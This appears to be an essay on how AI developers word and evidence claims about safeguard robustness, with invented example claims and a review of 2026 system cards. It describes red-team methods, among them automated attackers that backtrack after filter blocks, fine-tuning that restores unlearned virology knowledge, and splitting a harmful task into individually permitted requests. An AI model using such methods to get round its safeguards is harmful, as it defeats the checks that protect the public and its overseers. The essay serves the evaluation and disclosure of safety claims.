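A claim of protection could be worded like this invented example: "With its standard filters on, version 3.2 of our assistant resists most attempts to get help with breaking into computer systems. The claim covers people who can only send text and read the replies, don't know how the filters work, and spend up to 40 hours trying. Twelve experienced testers each spent 40 hours working alone on ten tasks. Two outside experts judged that one tester completed one task and the other eleven completed none. Nine of the twelve had broken an older version with a known weakness. An automated attacker of a kind we left out of training completed 6 of 200 tasks, with 400 messages for each. We have no proof that other attackers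 would do no better. The claim doesn't cover people who retrain the model or combine it with other AI systems. It ends when we change the model or its filters, or when anyone finds a method that works on most of the tasks."

Readers could not conclude from this that jailbreaks are impossible, since two attackers succeeded, or apply the result to fraud or weapons, which the testers didn't try. The counts also show that the success rate is uncertain, because one success in 12 campaigns gives a 95% upper limit of about a third.

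"The knowledge has been removed" needs a bigger change:

> This is an invented example. We trained Model U, released on 3 March, to do badly on expert questions about virology. Its accuracy on 1,000 questions with four options each fell from 68% to 27%, where guessing gives 25%. Anyone who downloads the weights can reverse this. We tried 60 fine-tuning attacks with different data and learning rates. The best reached 39% accuracy after 500 steps and 64% after 5,000. Editing the model's activations, which we had not trained it to resist, raised accuracy to 58%. We also fine-tuned the model on four fifths of a set of unconnected facts that it had unlearned. It then correctly answered 55% of questions about the remaining fifth, compared with 62% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. The claim doesn't cover people who put the missing facts in a prompt. We will withdraw the 500-step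 result if anyone exceeds 45% accuracy within 500 steps.

The full evidence contradicts the original claim. On the facts left out of fine-tuning, the unlearned model recovered 30 of the original model's 37 points above chance, so most of that knowledge was still in the weights. An accurate short version would be: "The model no longer answers these questions when asked normally, but fine-tuning restores most of the knowledge." Someone who saw only the fall from 68% to 27% might have thought it safe to publish the weights.

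The third claim, "the concept has been erased", might become:

> In this invented example, version 2 of our eraser edits the 768 numbers that our screening model computes for each job application. We proved that, on the 100,000 applications we used to fit the eraser, no linear predictor of gender has a lower log loss than a constant guess. On 20,000 new applications, newly trained linear classifiers predicted gender correctly 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neural networks trained on 50,000 labelled examples were right 91% of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier, a type we never used in development, was right 83% of the time. The claim covers readers who see only the edited numbers, not the application. It no longer applies if we retrain the screening model or if the mix of applicants changes.

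Suppose one company feeds these numbers to a linear scoring rule and another feeds them to a neural network. Both would find the loose claim reassuring. With the full version, the first company would know that it has some useful protection, and the second would know that its network could still use gender. Neither company can infer that its decisions are fair.

### What existing guidance asks for

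Published guidance covers different parts of a claim. For image classifiers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concentrated in 2019 on the attacker and asked for a precise threat model. Kaur concentrates on the strength of the evidence and offers a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm. They include:

- the threat model, and whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive
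- exact counts of trials and failures, and whether a trial means a prompt or a whole campaign
- how often the same procedure breaks a model known to be unsafe, and how often it breaks an acceptable one
- the success rate of attack families held out of training
- the strongest claim that the result supports.

The template has no separate fields for the attacker's access or for conditions that would void the claim, so a developer could fill in every field and still leave out important parts of the claim. Kaur says laboratories already hold the data they need. That seems optimistic for the rate at which a red team breaks acceptable models, which Kaur elsewhere calls hard to estimate.

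Public disclosures often omit even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the results of related trials were correlated.

Kaur's "claims ladder" gives the number of independent trials without a failure that a developer needs for each kind of claim. These are some of its figures, on the assumption that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one:

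| Claim | Unsafe model fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a stated limit | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds that the model is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A laboratory that runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench without a failure could claim a tenfold fall in the odds if the first column applies. If the last column applies, it could claim only an upper limit on the failure rate, and Kaur thinks it should report that limit instead of writing that it observed no harmful outputs. It is hard to know which column applies because there are few published estimates of failure rates for frontier models.

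Kaur also recommends that developers publish their harm categories, target failure rates and decision rules before testing. Otherwise a developer could test ten categories, find problems in three, and write a claim that covers only the other seven. Each statement in that claim might be true, but readers would not know that the developer had chosen its scope after seeing the results.

A template of this kind describes one piece of evidence. A safety case, like the debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues, combines several such pieces into one argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this form when it addresses the possibility that the company's own models are misaligned. It makes eight main claims, some with subclaims, and uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" to show how confident the company is in each. One claim is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Because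 this claim is stated separately, a critic can accept the evidence about known threats and still dispute whether the company has considered enough threats.

Safety cases have no agreed way to combine evidence numerically. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each source of evidence could shift the odds, and treating a safety case as unsound if it claims more confidence than all its sources together could support. Kaur hasn't formalised the idea and isn't sure it would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

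### How developers worded their claims in 2026

In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote about cyber misuse: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." The sentence makes clear that the claim rests on a search that found no such jailbreak, and the card identifies the model. But the sentence omits who searched, what access they had and how long they tried.

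The claim also depends on the meaning of "critical". Anthropic grades jailbreaks on four scales: how much capability the attacker gains, how many different tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. According to the Fable 5.1 card, a critical jailbreak would be easy to find, easy to use and universal, on a model that greatly increases what an attacker can do. A powerful jailbreak that only an expert could find might therefore not count as critical.

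Anthropic also reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the earlier Fable 5, although Franco's adaptive search got harmful answers from that model to about 5% of requests. Both findings can be true because Franco counted individual harmful answers rather than critical jailbreaks. In its post on the grading scheme, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing jailbreak severity and invites comments on its own. Until developers share one, "critical" may mean different things at different companies.

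The technical part of the Fable 5.1 card is much closer to a complete claim. It describes these two tests of the cyber safeguards:

| | Automated attacker | Trajectory Labs, an outside red team |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Complete a cyberattack task in a sealed test environment | Reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability |
| Budget | 400 calls to the model | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests |
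| Measure of success | An automated check that the attack worked | A working exploit from start to finish, using Fable 5.1 alone |
| Result | About as robust as Fable 5 | No working exploit and no universal jailbreak |

The automated attacker was a language model without safety training. It could detect when the filters had blocked a request, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Anthropic's description of this test omits what information the attacker had about the filters beforehand, which can make a large difference to the results.

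Anthropic concludes from its robustness evidence that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". That wording is more careful than "robust to jailbreaks", but it still doesn't specify an attacker. Safeguards that hold off a red team for 74 hours might only delay a criminal group with a year to work on them. A fuller sentence would include the budgets from the table.

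The result of the outside test also depends on how success is measured. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and so also permitted. Under Anthropic's policy, the measure is what the model agrees to do, and by that measure the filters made no mistake. A reader worried about what attackers can assemble from permitted answers would want a different measure. The phrase "using Fable 5.1 alone" also excludes anyone who completes the missing steps with another model.

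Anthropic separately reports coverage, meaning how many harmful requests the filters flag in an ordinary test set, and Fable 5.1 reached the maximum score. A filter can have perfect coverage of plain requests and still fail on disguised ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also separates coverage from adversarial robustness, and it assesses cybersecurity separately from chemical and biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection. These divisions help readers see which kind of test produced a score, but they don't by themselves specify the attacker's knowledge or budget.

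Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Anthropic calls the safeguards of Opus 5.5 "comparably robust" to those of Fable 5.1, and uses the same words to compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. If each comparison allowed for a small decline, a series of them could hide a large one. The Fable 5.1 card reduces this problem by reporting results for four models, including Fable 5, on the same updated test. A small test may also fail to detect a real difference. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer who writes "comparable" should therefore state how large a difference the test could have detected.

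Results from different companies are even harder to compare. Writing about older models, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave attack success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. It added that neither measure was complete.

A claim can also become broader when an announcement restates a technical document. According to the card's summary, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". That wording omits that the two models may have tied on some tests, and that the result covers only the attacks Anthropic tried.

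According to the announcement, outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release. METR (2026) studied how much Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research, with ten business days of access for its capability tests. It did not try to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR's involvement is therefore not evidence of protection against jailbreaks.

Some safety frameworks define their risk thresholds partly by the kind of attacker a model could help. Under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, a model reaches the threshold CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model described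 as "below CB-2" could therefore still give dangerous help to a novice who wants to make a known weapon.

### Objections to narrow claims

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs a yes or no, and a page of qualifications can look like a way to avoid giving one. But the decision depends on which attackers the model will face, and a loose claim gives no way to check whether the tests covered them. Kaur shows how a decision-maker can turn a tolerance for risk into a required amount of evidence. Let *L* be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one, and let *O* be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model makes sense if

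P(result | unsafe) / P(result | acceptable) ≤ 1 / (*L* · *O*).

If an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a delay and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. According to the claims ladder, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, but 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. A decision-maker who starts with odds of one to ten that the model is unsafe can accept a ratio of 0.1, which takes 458 clean trials at the 1% failure rate.

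People may disagree about the costs and the starting odds, and the formula can't account for attackers outside the test. Narrow claims at least make that remaining risk visible, so decision-makers can address it in other ways. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 without expecting its filters to be perfectly robust. It set them to block more than necessary, including some harmless work, because of the model's stronger cyber abilities. It also limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

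Listing excluded attackers could also help criminals find weaknesses. Some of this information is of little use to them, since anyone who downloads a model's weights already knows that they can try fine-tuning. Keeping quiet about that gap mainly misleads customers and regulators. The risk is more serious for a specific weakness that nobody has fixed. In that case, a developer can reasonably publish the scope of the problem but withhold the method, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. A developer can also share the details privately with regulators or outside testers. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks they find in Fable 5 through a reporting programme.

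A developer can define the attackers a claim covers by what they are able to do. "Anyone who can only send text, with at most 10,000 messages" includes people who use techniques that don't exist yet. A list of techniques, such as role-play, translation and encoded text, is always incomplete because it doesn't cover the next one somebody invents.

This broader definition makes the claim harder to support, because a red team can try only a small part of the attacks possible in 10,000 messages. The developer then has to report the class of attackers that the claim covers separately from the attackers that somebody tested. If the release decision also requires that no important class is missing, the developer should argue for that directly, as Anthropic does in its risk report, where one of the claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient.
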